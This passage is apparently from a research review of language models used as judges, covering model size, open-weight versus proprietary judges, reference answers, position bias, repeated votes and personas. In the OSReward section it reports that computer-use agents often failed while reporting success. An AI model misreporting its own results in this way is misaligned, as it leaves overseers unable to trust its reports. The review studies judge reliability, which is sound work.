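| Phi 4 (14 billion) | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

A good reference helped every judge, especially on questions the judge couldn't answer itself. Krumdick and colleagues point out that a small judge such as Qwen 2.5 7B can do better with a human-written reference than GPT-4o does without one.

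On questions each judge couldn't answer, GPT-4o led Qwen by 0.09 without a reference and by 0.20 with one. The comparison is rough because the two judges failed on different questions, but it suggests that stronger judges also make better use of a reference. Larger judges were not always better. Yi has almost five times as many parameters as Qwen and did worse in every column.

A poor reference can be worse than none, even for a strong judge. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, using its own answer as the reference lowered its agreement with the experts from 0.30 to 0.16. The researchers had people edit good references to make them subtly wrong. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five judges was 0.69 with the good references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. When the researchers checked 40 existing MT-Bench references, all written by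 GPT-4, they found that 15 were incorrect or had faulty reasoning.

A judge of similarity is always given a reference text, and that text can't be wrong in the same way, because the judge only has to decide which candidate is closer to it. A large model's extra knowledge should therefore matter less than it does when a judge has to work out which answer is correct. But the judge still has to follow the instructions and decide which resemblances count. Linhardt and colleagues always gave the models a reference word, and the Qwen models still gained 35 points from the smallest to the largest.

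Yang and colleagues found no benefit from size when their judges scored 200 answers from Judge's Verdict, a benchmark that supplies a reference for each answer. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters matched the human score 59.5% of the time, and the one with 32 billion matched it 53% of the time. The margins of error are about 7 points, so this is weak evidence that agreement falls with size, but a large gain is unlikely.

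### Which results can be compared

The next table lists the main results for models of known size. Models with the same letter share a family, task and prompt, so size is the main difference between them. Comparing models with different letters does not reliably show the effect of size.

| Group | Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
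| A | Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Similarity choice, single words | 44% |
| A | Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Similarity choice, single words | 57% |
| A | Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 3 | Similarity choice, single words | 70% |
| A | Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 7 | Similarity choice, single words | 79% |
| B | Gemma 2 | 2 | 2 | Similarity choice, single words | 70% |
| B | Gemma 2 | 9 | 9 | Similarity choice, single words | 83% |
| C | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 8 | Checking criteria | 73.2 (Macro-F1) |
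| C | Llama 3.1 | 70 | 70 | Checking criteria | 75.4 (Macro-F1) |
| C | Llama 3.1 | 405 | 405 | Checking criteria | 77.0 (Macro-F1) |
| C, 70 billion only | Llama 3.3 | 70 | 70 | Checking criteria | 76.7 (Macro-F1) |
| D | Qwen3 Instruct | 30 | 3 | Checking criteria | 75.5 (Macro-F1) |
| D | Qwen3 Instruct | 235 | 22 | Checking criteria | 77.3 (Macro-F1) |
| E | Qwen3 | 4 | 4 | Writing definitions, hard items | 83.5% |
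| E | Qwen3 | 14 | 14 | Writing definitions, hard items | 89.9% |
| E | Qwen3 | 32 | 32 | Writing definitions, hard items | 91.3% |
| F | Gemma 3 | 4 | 4 | Writing definitions, hard items | 63.7% |
| F | Gemma 3 | 12 | 12 | Writing definitions, hard items | 79.6% |
| F | Gemma 3 | 27 | 27 | Writing definitions, hard items | 80.4% |
| G | Qwen3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Quality choice, LLMBar | 46.3% |
| G | Qwen3 | 4 | 4 | Quality choice, LLMBar | 61.7% |
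| G | Qwen3 | 32 | 32 | Quality choice, LLMBar | 67.8% |

Only groups A and B contain results in which a judge chose the more similar text. Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1 70B are the same size but were trained differently, so comparing them shows the effect of the newer training.

### Is there a scaling curve?

Nobody seems to have published a scaling curve, an equation that predicts performance from model size, for similarity choices. Linhardt and colleagues plot accuracy against parameter count but don't fit an equation.

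The data would not support a simple extrapolation to larger models. Accuracy in the Qwen 2.5 family rose by about 9 points each time the parameter count doubled. If that continued, a model with 32 billion parameters would score 99%, which is hard to believe when the average person matches the majority only 82% of the time. Accuracy must level off at some point, but the largest models in the study are too small to show where.

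It may be better to fit sensitivity than accuracy, because sensitivity has no upper limit. For a model with $N$ parameters, one could try

$$\gamma(N) = cN^{\alpha}$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants for one family and one prompt. Accuracy at each similarity gap would then follow from the paired-comparison model. Applied to the results of Zubillaga and colleagues, this gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.17 for Qwen3 and 0.13 for Llama 3.1, or roughly 12% and 9% more sensitivity for each doubling in size. These are rough figures from a task in which the language model isn't the judge, and no single value of $\alpha$ would describe Gemma 3, which hardly improved after 12 billion parameters.

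A proper test of the effect of model size would use one model family at five or more sizes, with the same prompt and with text triplets that people have sorted by difficulty. The similarity choices that Studdiford and colleagues collected from 77 open-weight models could be a starting point, although their triplets are also single words.

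## Comparisons of open-weight and proprietary judges

Since 2024 several studies have given open-weight and proprietary models the same judging task, though the task is almost never to choose which of two texts is closer to a reference. In most of these studies the best open-weight judges come within a few points of the best proprietary ones, and in some they do better.

### Scoring answers against a reference

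*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 43 open-weight and 11 proprietary judges on 1,994 answers to factual questions. (Yang and colleagues took their 200 answers from the same benchmark.) Each judge received the question, a reference answer and a system's answer, and scored how well the two answers matched as 0, 2 or 4. It scored each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and the researchers averaged the two scores. Three experts also scored every answer on an equivalent scale.

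This test is closer to a similarity choice than most tests of judges are, because the judge compares a text with a reference. But the judge sees only one candidate and assesses whether its facts are right. An answer that repeats the reference word for word except for a wrong date should score badly, although most readers would call the two texts similar.

A judge had to pass two tests. The first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. A judge that scores every answer 0.3 too low can still pass, because a constant difference does not affect correlation. The second test therefore used Cohen's kappa, which falls when scores differ in this way. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and a judge passed if its average kappa with them was no more than one standard deviation below that.

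Thirty-six judges passed the first test and 27 passed both. Of the 43 open-weight judges, 22 passed both (51%), as did 5 of the 11 proprietary ones (45%). The proprietary judges that passed both were GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and two small Gemini models, while GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat failed.

Four judges, all open-weight, agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another, by over one standard deviation. Han and colleagues leave open whether these judges are more reliable than people or miss subtleties on which people reasonably differ. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa. It had also written some of the answers, but that probably doesn't explain its lead, since a judge that favoured its own answers would tend to agree less with the experts.

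The kappas are safer to rely on than the pass marks. Under the published formula, any judge with a kappa below 0.801 should fall below the human average, but Llama 3.1 70B, with a kappa of 0.798, is reported to be 0.61 standard deviations above it.

Han and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size. Some comparisons support them. Mistral NeMo passed with only 12 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open-weight model with 20 billion parameters did slightly better than its 120-billion sibling. Within most families, though, the larger models agreed with the experts much more:

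- Gemma 3 had a kappa of 0.56 with 1 billion parameters, 0.69 with 12 billion and 0.81 with 27 billion.
- Qwen 2.5 had 0.53 with 7 billion, 0.75 with 32 billion and 0.79 with 72 billion.
- Llama 3.1 had 0.73 with 8 billion, 0.80 with 70 billion and 0.79 with 405 billion.

For choosing which of two texts is closer to a reference, the correlation test may be more relevant than kappa. A judge that scores every text too harshly gets a lower kappa but still ranks the two candidates correctly. The best open-weight judge (Llama 3 70B, at 0.880) and the best proprietary judge (GPT-4.5, at 0.874) have nearly the same correlation.

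### Averages depend on which models are included

In *Judge's Verdict*, the average kappa is 0.75 for the proprietary judges and 0.71 for the open-weight ones. (These averages and the other group figures below are calculated here from the published tables.) The median is higher for the open-weight judges, at 0.75 compared with 0.73. Nearly half of the gap between the averages comes from one open-weight model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which had a kappa of almost zero. Without the 14 open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the open-weight average is slightly higher than the proprietary one.

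A researcher can widen the gap in average accuracy between open-weight and proprietary judges just by adding more tiny open-weight models to the study. The open-weight average is the accuracy to expect from an open-weight model picked at random from the study, which few people need to know.

An earlier study, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), has the opposite problem, because only two of its 11 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, were proprietary. It tested the models on 20 datasets of human judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how coherent a summary is.

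For judgments that put a text into a category, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B both had an average kappa of 0.28, ahead of the proprietary Gemini 1.5 at 0.22. For graded judgments, GPT-4o had the highest average rank correlation with people, at 0.50. Gemini scored about the same as the open-weight Llama and Mixtral 8x22B, with all three at 0.43 or 0.44.

Kappa varied far more by task than by model. GPT-4o's kappa ranged from −0.24 on one set of safety judgments to 0.84 on ordinary pairs from LLMBar, where the judge chooses the better text. On LLMBar's deliberately misleading pairs, the kappas were 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.46 for Llama and 0.29 for Gemini. The study did not test choices about which text is closer to a reference, and its results are too uneven to predict how the same models would do on them.

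*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 proprietary and 10 open-weight judges on a task much further from text similarity. An AI agent tries to do something on a computer or phone, such as editing a spreadsheet. The judge reads a log of the agent's actions and reasoning, looks at the last five screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded. People labeled 1,019 of these runs.

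Proprietary judges averaged 86.1% accuracy and open-weight judges 79.9%. Leaving out the three weakest open-weight judges, all from the Qwen3-VL family, cuts the gap from 6.2 points to 3.4. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to small open-weight models, but family seems to matter more than size, because of those three judges, the one with 235 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 8 billion.

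The best open-weight judge, Kimi K2.5, scored 85.9%, compared with 89.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The best open-weight and proprietary models were also close in ProfBench, where Qwen3 235B scored 77.3 and GPT-5 scored 78.1, respectively.

### Strict and lenient judges

On the 284 hardest runs in OSReward, the gap looks much larger. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% and the best open-weight judge, Qwen3.5 397B, scored 58.5%. Most of the difference comes from Qwen accepting failed runs as successful. The agent had failed in 70% of these runs, often while reporting success. Qwen recognised 92% of the successes but only 44% of the failures, whereas Claude recognised about 70% of each. If successes and failures count equally, Qwen scores 67.9% and Claude still scores 69.7%.

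Proprietary judges can make the opposite mistake. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn plain-language requirements into formulas of a formal logic (for example, the requirement that a drone can guarantee its return to base). Six judges then decided whether each formula meant the same as an expert-written reference formula. The table compares the judges' verdicts with experts' verdicts on 598 formulas.

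| Judge | Access | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Open-weight | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary | 50.7% | 0.16 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 rejected formulas that differed from the reference only in a name, such as "patient_discharged" instead of "discharged", although the prompt told judges to accept such changes. Both models rejected 1,167 formulas that Llama accepted, and they never both accepted a formula that Llama rejected. Experts had checked some of these disputed formulas, and they agreed with Llama on 160 and with the GPT models on 26. GPT-5.4 was just as strict with its own formulas, accepting 63% of them, compared with 86% for Llama.

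The sample was chosen to include many formulas on which the judges disagreed, so all six would probably agree with experts more often on ordinary formulas. All the judges also had the same prompt, and a firmer instruction about names might have helped the two strict models.

Aruta and colleagues go further and describe judging ability as inversely related to formula-writing ability. The evidence is thin because only two of the six judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, also wrote formulas in the study, and their best accuracies as writers (84.3% and 85.6%) are too close to show which is the better writer on 218 test items.

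A judge that is too strict or too lenient could do poorly in both of these studies and still be good at choosing which of two texts is closer to a reference, because that choice doesn't require it to decide how similar is similar enough.

The GPT models' error might carry over, though. Suppose one candidate keeps the reference formula's structure but renames a term, and the other keeps every term but changes "always" to "eventually". A judge that gives too much weight to names could choose the second. Under the SemEval guidelines, annotators should ignore names, so the same weighting would cause errors on stories.

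### Judges trained for judging

Some developers retrain open-weight models to act as judges. According to Han and colleagues' survey, Prometheus, an early example with 13 billion parameters, reached a correlation of 0.897 with human scores when it had a scoring rubric written for the task. Its successor, Prometheus 2, is meant to apply whatever criteria a user supplies.

Biskupski and Kleber found that it adapted poorly, doing worse than the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 7B on the similarity pairs and on six of the other seven tasks. It did better only at spotting personal information. They suggest that the unfamiliar two-way verdicts or a lack of reference answers may have hurt its performance.

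They also tested four models trained to detect harmful content, and each was worse than Qwen on average. But one, Granite 3 Guardian, beat Qwen on four of the six tasks within its intended use, which suggests that specialised training can work as long as the task stays the same.

To make OS-Shepherd (2026), Sun and colleagues had several strong judges label computer agents' runs and kept about 70,000 runs on which nearly all the judges agreed. They then trained open-weight Qwen3.5 models on the verdicts and the reasoning behind them, using reasoning from the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro where they could. The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 76.7% to 86.1%, level with the average proprietary judge, and from 39.4% to 60.2% on the hardest runs.

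A second round of training concentrated on failed runs that the model had wrongly accepted. Sun and colleagues report that this hardly changed how well the model told successes from failures and mainly made it stricter. It moved the threshold, and that part of the gain would not help a model choose which of two texts is closer to a reference.

They report that the reduced leniency carried over to other benchmarks for computer agents. It is less clear whether the training helps with even slightly different judgments. The 9-billion-parameter version scored 49.0 when rating how efficiently an agent had worked and whether it had stuck to the task, even though more than 60% of its training samples included such ratings. Giving every run the same rating would score 50. The 35-billion-parameter version scored 56.8.

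Training on similarity choices has had mixed results. Four SemEval-2026 teams fine-tuned a language model for the main track and scored 74.75%, 69.75%, 68.5% and 61.25%, while GPT-4o-mini scored 67% without extra training. The only large training set the organisers supplied was easy and synthetic, so better training data might help.

### Open and proprietary models on the same triplets

No published study seems to have given current open-weight and proprietary judges the same similarity triplets with the same prompt. SemEval-2026 comes closest, because all the teams answered the same 400 triplets. A team that prompted Llama 3.2 scored 55.5%, well below GPT-4o-mini, while Kawada and Holyoak scored 72.75% with a system built on the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the teams wrote their own prompts, and the text-only Llama 3.2 models have just 1 or 3 billion parameters, so the scores provide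 very little evidence about the effect of openness itself.

The embedding track offers a slightly better comparison. Hatzel and colleagues report that the two best teams, at 72% and 71.25%, used a proprietary embedding model from Google. The third team retrained an open-weight Qwen embedding model with 8 billion parameters and scored 70.5%, six triplets behind first place.

A fair comparison would use the same triplets, candidate order and rule for refusals for every judge. It would also give them the same allowance for written reasoning, since that alone nearly closed the gap between GPT-5's sizes in ProfBench. A single shared prompt may happen to suit one model, so it would be better to try several prompts on every judge and publish all the results. When makers keep the sizes of proprietary models secret, researchers can match them with open-weight models by price and release date instead.

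The comparison also needs more triplets than most tests have. Suppose one judge is 4 points more accurate than another, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of triplets. McNemar's test would need about 980 triplets to detect the difference 80% of the time. The 100 human-labelled triplets in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* are far too few. The SemEval data has 1,039, and Hatzel and colleagues recommend using all of them in future evaluations.

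Even that test would be unfair to the two commercial models that the organisers used to filter it, and perhaps to their close relatives.

### Versions, repeatability and cost

Bavaresco and colleagues warn that later comparisons become invalid or impossible once the maker of a proprietary model retrains or retires it. Dated versions help while the maker still offers them. Hatzel and colleagues, for instance, specify the GPT-4o-mini release of July 18, 2024. In OSReward, only 2 of the 17 proprietary judges have a date in their published identifier. Undated names can also refer to fixed versions, but a reader can't tell from the name alone.

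Keeping a copy of an open-weight model solves that problem, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Biskupski and Kleber ran 12 judges five times on the same items at a temperature of 0. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every judge and prompt. Small open-weight models such as Gemma 2 9B were more consistent than both GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. At a temperature of 0.7, Sun and colleagues found that 6% to 9% of verdicts changed from one run to the next. The most consistent judge they tested was the proprietary GPT-5.5.

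Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also read its answer probabilities directly, which is much more precise than counting repeated votes. With Kawada and Holyoak's eight votes per triplet, the estimated probability can only be a multiple of 12.5%. If the judge's true probability of choosing A is 60%, the standard error is about 17 percentage points.

Open-weight judges are not always cheaper than proprietary ones. The next table gives the cost of judging all 1,019 OSReward runs once, mostly at the makers' list prices and otherwise at May 2026 market rates.

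| Judge | Access | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hardest runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 89.7% | 69.7% | $86.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 89.5% | 67.3% | $45.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Proprietary | 87.0% | 57.0% | $2.02 |
| OS-Shepherd 9B | Open-weight | 86.1% | 60.2% | $1.36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 85.9% | 54.8% | $20.37 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Open-weight | 85.8% | 58.5% | $7.96 |

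Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than Kimi K2.5 on both sets of runs and cost a tenth as much, so a large open-weight model can cost more to run than a small proprietary one. This should still hold even though plain text triplets would cost less to judge than logs with screenshots, and the table doesn't include the newest models.

The choice is often simpler for confidential texts, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines. Aruta and colleagues designed their system to run this way so that a company never has to send its requirements to an outside service. A company loses this advantage if it uses an open-weight model through someone else's service.

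### Refusals

Some proprietary services screen inputs with a safety filter, which can block texts that are harmless or that researchers have good reason to study. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini from their study because filters blocked inputs that looked illegal or harmful. Microsoft's filter blocked two inputs in Aruta and colleagues' study, including a quotation from Shakespeare. The two SemEval teams that had trouble with filters, JCT and CITD@UIT, were judging stories that contained nothing overtly offensive.

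Running an open-weight model locally avoids the outside filter, but the model may still refuse because of its training. Llama 3.3 70B declined to judge some of the harmful examples in Biskupski and Kleber's study, and GPT-4o and Gemini occasionally did the same. In Bavaresco and colleagues' study, models gave especially few valid answers about toxicity and safety, and many answered medical questions with an explanation instead of a verdict.

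Studies also differ in how they count refusals, which affects accuracy just as the rule for ties does. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid answers with random ones, while Sun and colleagues counted them as errors. Dropping the refused triplets usually raises the score, but the score then covers only subjects on which the judge gives an answer.

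## Repeated, reversed and pooled judgments

A judge that is given the same triplet twice may answer differently the second time, especially if the candidates have swapped places. Such changes are weaker evidence of a poor judge than researchers often assume. Researchers also collect many answers to one triplet and take the majority to cancel out errors, but many of the errors remain.

### Does an inconsistent judge rank texts badly?

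Brocai and Becker tested how well order consistency predicts a judge's usefulness. Their judges compared texts on quality, not similarity. They chose which of two school texts from the CLEAR corpus students would find easier to understand, and which of two argumentative essays by tenth-grade students was better. The researchers took 200 texts from each corpus and showed every pair to each judge in both orders. They turned each judge's choices into a ranking and compared it with the ranking from human ratings.

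The table gives the results for readability. "Close" and "far" pairs are the quarters with the smallest and largest gaps in the teachers' ratings.

| Judge | Choice kept, all pairs | Choice kept, close pairs | Choice kept, far pairs | Reversals that favour the first text | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 61% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 97% | 0.83 |
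| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 89% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 89% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 99% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 4B's ranking was not significantly worse than that of GPT-5.4 nano, although Gemma reversed 78% of its choices when the order of the two texts was swapped and GPT-5.4 nano reversed only 22%. Gemma would look useless by the usual standard, which is how often a judge reverses its choices. Its reversals always favoured the text shown first. The choices it kept were mostly those where the gap between the texts was large enough to overcome this bias, and there were enough of them to place most texts roughly in order. The reversed choices counted as ties and did little harm to the ranking.

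Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley-Terry model. If $\Delta$ is the scaled gap between two texts, the log-probabilities of the two possible outcomes differ by exactly that gap:

$$\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta$$

At a gap of 0.2, the better text wins at odds of 1.2 to 1, so a wrong choice is unsurprising and barely affects the ranking. At a gap of 4, the odds are 55 to 1, and a wrong choice is strong evidence that the judge is flawed. In a simulation, all the judges agreed with the human choices exactly 60% of the time and differed only in where their errors fell. The rankings got much worse as the errors moved from pairs with small gaps to pairs with large ones.

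Across the 12 combinations of judge and corpus, consistency on far pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for consistency on close pairs, and neither was statistically significant. All 12 points come from the same six judges, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. On the essays alone, the correlation for consistency on all pairs was about 0.83 (calculated here from the published figures).

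There is also a practical difficulty, because a researcher needs human ratings of the texts to know which pairs are far apart, and could use those ratings to measure the judge's accuracy directly.

How well the argument applies to similarity choices depends on their purpose. If a judge compares many candidates with one reference text to rank them by closeness, reversals on close pairs should also have little effect on the ranking. A test like SemEval-2026 has no ranking to recover, so an error on a close triplet counts as much as any other.

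The direction of a judge's position bias also varied with the task. When GPT-5.4 mini reversed a choice, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on readability and 3% on the essays. For both Ministral models, the shares were 89% and 2%. Researchers therefore can't use the position bias measured on one task to correct judgments on another.

*FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that difficulty and position bias are partly separate problems for judges. When the order of two English-to-Chinese translations was swapped, judges kept an average of 65.6% of their choices about faithfulness and 67.4% of those about fluency, but order alone did not explain their lower agreement with people on hard cases. This fits the theory of paired comparison, in which close pairs are hard even for a judge with no position bias.

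### Has position bias disappeared?

The SemEval organisers, Hatzel and colleagues, suggest that most modern models no longer have a position bias. The competing systems chose story A an average of 191 times out of 400, while A was the labelled answer 208 times. The organisers contrast this with the strong biases that *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied in 15 judges making quality choices.

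Balanced totals can't rule out position bias. If half the systems chose A 240 times and the other half 160 times, the average would be an even 200 although every system was biased. A single system's total can also balance if it favours the first story on some triplets and the second on others, which the results for GPT-5.4 mini suggest might happen. Some entries compared embeddings, which have no first or second position to favour. Others swapped the stories to remove position bias, so their totals reflect that correction as well as the model's own choices.

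The totals aren't all balanced, either. The team JCT chose A only 40.75% of the time, and CICL26 did so on just 86 of 400 triplets. CICL26 was one of two teams that reported swapping the stories to correct for position bias, so perhaps its rule for settling reversed choices favoured B. (Hatzel and colleagues say that the average without CICL26 is 196.4. Removing one of 44 systems would raise it only to about 193, so either a figure is wrong or the average covers fewer systems.)

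The organisers looked for a preference for A, but recent models that judge quality often favour the text shown second. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare article summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first on only one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had little bias.

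In a benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) announced on X, judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model reversed 45% of its decisive choices when the order of the versions was swapped, and GPT-5.4 reversed 66%. A judge that guesses with no position bias will reverse half its choices, so a 45% rate can occur without position bias, but unbiased guessing can't explain 66%. If the two versions are equally good, a judge has to pick its favoured position about 78% of the time to reverse that often.

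CascadeMind, the SemEval system of Kawada and Holyoak, gives more direct evidence on similarity choices. When A was the right answer, it chose A on 143 of 208 triplets, or 68.8%. When B was right, it chose B on 149 of 192, or 77.6%. The 9-point difference barely exceeds its margin of error, so it is modest evidence that the system favours the second story. To settle the question, researchers would need to show the same judge the same triplets in both orders and count the reversals in each direction. None of these results comes from such a test.

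People have the bias too, but in the SemEval data theirs was larger and went the other way, with annotators choosing the first story about 58% of the time. If the first story was closer on half the triplets, an overall accuracy of 78% implies that annotators were right about 86% of the time when the first story was closer and 70% when the second was.

Every annotator of a triplet saw the stories in the same order, so the bias pushed them all towards the same answer. By the same arithmetic, a label that two annotators agreed on is about 96% likely to be right if they chose the second story they saw and 89% if they chose the first. The organisers shuffled the stories again before releasing them, which stops a system from gaining by favouring A but doesn't correct the labels.

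### Asking the same judge eight times

CascadeMind's prompt asks which story is closer to the reference on theme, course of action and outcome, and the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers A or B with no written reasoning. The program collects eight answers at a temperature of 1.0, high enough for them to vary. It then works as follows:

1. If at least seven of the eight votes agree, the program accepts that answer.
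2. Otherwise it collects 24 more votes and takes the majority of all 32.
3. If the vote is tied at 16 each, five simple similarity measures decide.

On the 200 development triplets, one vote was right 68% of the time, the majority of eight votes 76.5%, and the majority of three sets of eight 78%. Those are useful gains for very little effort, since the service returns eight answers to a single request. They are also much smaller than they would be if the errors were independent. For an odd number of votes $n$, each right with probability $p$, the chance that the majority is right is

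$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is 0.68, the majority of nine independent votes would be correct about 87% of the time. With eight votes and ties broken at random, the figure would be 85%, and with 24 votes it would be about 97%.

The votes fall short because the chance of a right answer differs from one triplet to the next. More votes make the majority more likely to be right on a triplet where the model picks the right story 80% of the time, but more likely to be wrong on one where it does so only 30% of the time. With unlimited votes, accuracy would equal the share of triplets on which the model picks the right story more than half the time. Going from eight votes to 24 added only 1.5 points, so for this model and prompt that share is probably not much above 78%.

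The votes are also a guide to which answers to trust. Kawada and Holyoak ran the full system on 100 development triplets:

| How the votes fell | Share of triplets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At least seven of the first eight agreed | 74% | 85% |
| Majority of 32 votes | 21% | 67% |
| Tied at 16 votes each | 5% | 61% (11 of 18, from a separate set) |

The decline is plausible, but the lower rows contain only 21 and 18 triplets, so their margins of error are 20 points or more. The 61% is the accuracy of the five backup measures, not of the votes, because a tied vote gives no answer. Those measures scored only 53% when applied to all 100 triplets.

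Routing only hard triplets to extra votes saves computation, averaging 1.78 requests per triplet instead of four, but it is unclear how it could improve accuracy much. A triplet on which seven of eight votes agree would rarely get a different answer from 32 votes, so routing should give nearly the same answers as collecting 32 votes every time. Kawada and Holyoak credit routing with nearly all of the system's gains, but their figures don't support that, because they tested the full system (81%) on 100 triplets and plain voting (78%) on 200.

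CascadeMind scored 72.75% on the test set, about 8 points lower than on the 100 development triplets. With samples of this size, a drop that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The drop may be due partly to bad luck and partly to choices made while looking at the development results.

Repeating a question in the same order can also make position bias worse. All eight votes from one CascadeMind request come from the same prompt, with the stories in the same order. Suppose A is closer by a scaled gap of 0.5, but the judge favours the second position with a strength of 1. Each vote then has a 38% chance of being right when A is first and an 82% chance when A is second. If A is always first, the majority of a large number of votes would almost certainly be for B. If half the votes come from each order, the average chance is 60%, and the majority tends towards A as votes accumulate.

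In the model from the theory section, that holds however strong the position bias is, because the closer candidate's chance of being chosen, averaged over the two orders, always exceeds 50%. A very strong bias only increases the number of votes needed. Swapping helps less with a deterministic judge, since its two answers on such a triplet always produce a tie.

### Thirty-one personas

Repeated votes may share errors because they come from one model and one prompt, so varying both might help. Upravitelev and colleagues tried this on the SemEval triplets with 31 personas, each a short instruction about who the judge should be. Eighteen were "practitioners" with a way of reading texts, such as a literary critic, a psychoanalyst or a fact-checker. The other 13 were lay people, including a taxi driver, a nurse and a 16th-century pirate. Each of three open-weight models judged every triplet as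 each persona, giving 93 votes per triplet.

The table shows accuracy on the 200 development triplets, averaged over ten runs. Repeat agreement is how often a persona gave its most common answer when asked the same question ten times.

| Model | One persona | Majority of 31 | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 69.1% | 74.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 74.5% | 91.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 57.0% | 60.8% | 72.3% |
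| All three together | 66.0% | 75.8% (93 votes) | 82.2% |

Accuracy rose with the number of voters and levelled off by about 30. As with CascadeMind, the gains were far below what independent votes would give. Even 31 independent voters with gpt-oss-20b's accuracy of 57% would be right about 78% of the time. Gemma gained the least, and its answers also changed the least from run to run. Pooling all three models beat Gemma's majority vote by only 1.3 points, or two or three triplets.

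Upravitelev and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of personas' errors on the same triplets. It averaged 0.388 among practitioner personas and 0.461 among lay personas. Practitioner personas in this analysis were wrong 29% of the time. Two of them were both wrong on 16.4% of triplets, compared with the 8.4% expected if their errors were unrelated.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of what this costs. If $n$ voters have an average error correlation of $r$, the share of them that is right varies as much as it would for

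$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent voters. For the 18 practitioners this is about 2.4, and for the 13 lay people about 2.0. Adding more practitioners of the same kind could never raise it above $1/r$, or 2.6.

Practitioners were slightly less accurate than lay people individually (71.0% against 71.7%), but their majority vote was slightly more accurate (76.0% against 75.3%). The researchers see this as an argument for diversity. Lower error correlation could produce the pattern, but the 0.7-point difference between the majority votes is only one or two answers on 200 triplets, and it shrinks to 0.5 points when the two groups are the same size.

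The two personas that read stories in terms of gender were among the three least accurate, at about 64%. Other personas also tended to be wrong more often when their explanations used words such as "gender roles", but these associations are very weak, with correlations no stronger than 0.05. Upravitelev and colleagues note that such readings may be valid even though the labels don't reflect them. Still, instructing a judge to attend to gender can draw it away from the SemEval definition, which doesn't single out gender.

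On almost every triplet, at least one of a model's 31 personas was right. This is little evidence that the models judge well, because with two possible answers, 31 random guesses would do just as well. The least accurate model, gpt-oss-20b, had the highest share of triplets with at least one right answer, 99.8%.

The gap between development and test scores was large here too. A simple majority of all the votes scored 75.8% on the development set and 70.25% on the test set. The researchers also tested every possible group of eight personas. The best group on the development set scored 82% there but 70.5% on the test set, one triplet better than the full vote. There are 7.9 million ways to choose eight personas from 31, so with only 200 triplets some groups will score very well by chance.

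Disagreement among the votes helped identify hard triplets. The personas were more often right on triplets where their answers were more consistent over ten runs (a correlation of 0.61), and this consistency predicted accuracy much better than their stated confidence did. But agreement between a judge's runs is still weak evidence that its answer is right. Even on the triplets where CascadeMind's votes agreed most, 15% of its answers didn't match the label.

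### Choices that go round in a circle

With more than two candidates, a judge can contradict itself without reversing any single choice. It may find A closer to the reference than B, B closer than C, and C closer than A. These choices are non-transitive, so no ranking is consistent with all three choices.

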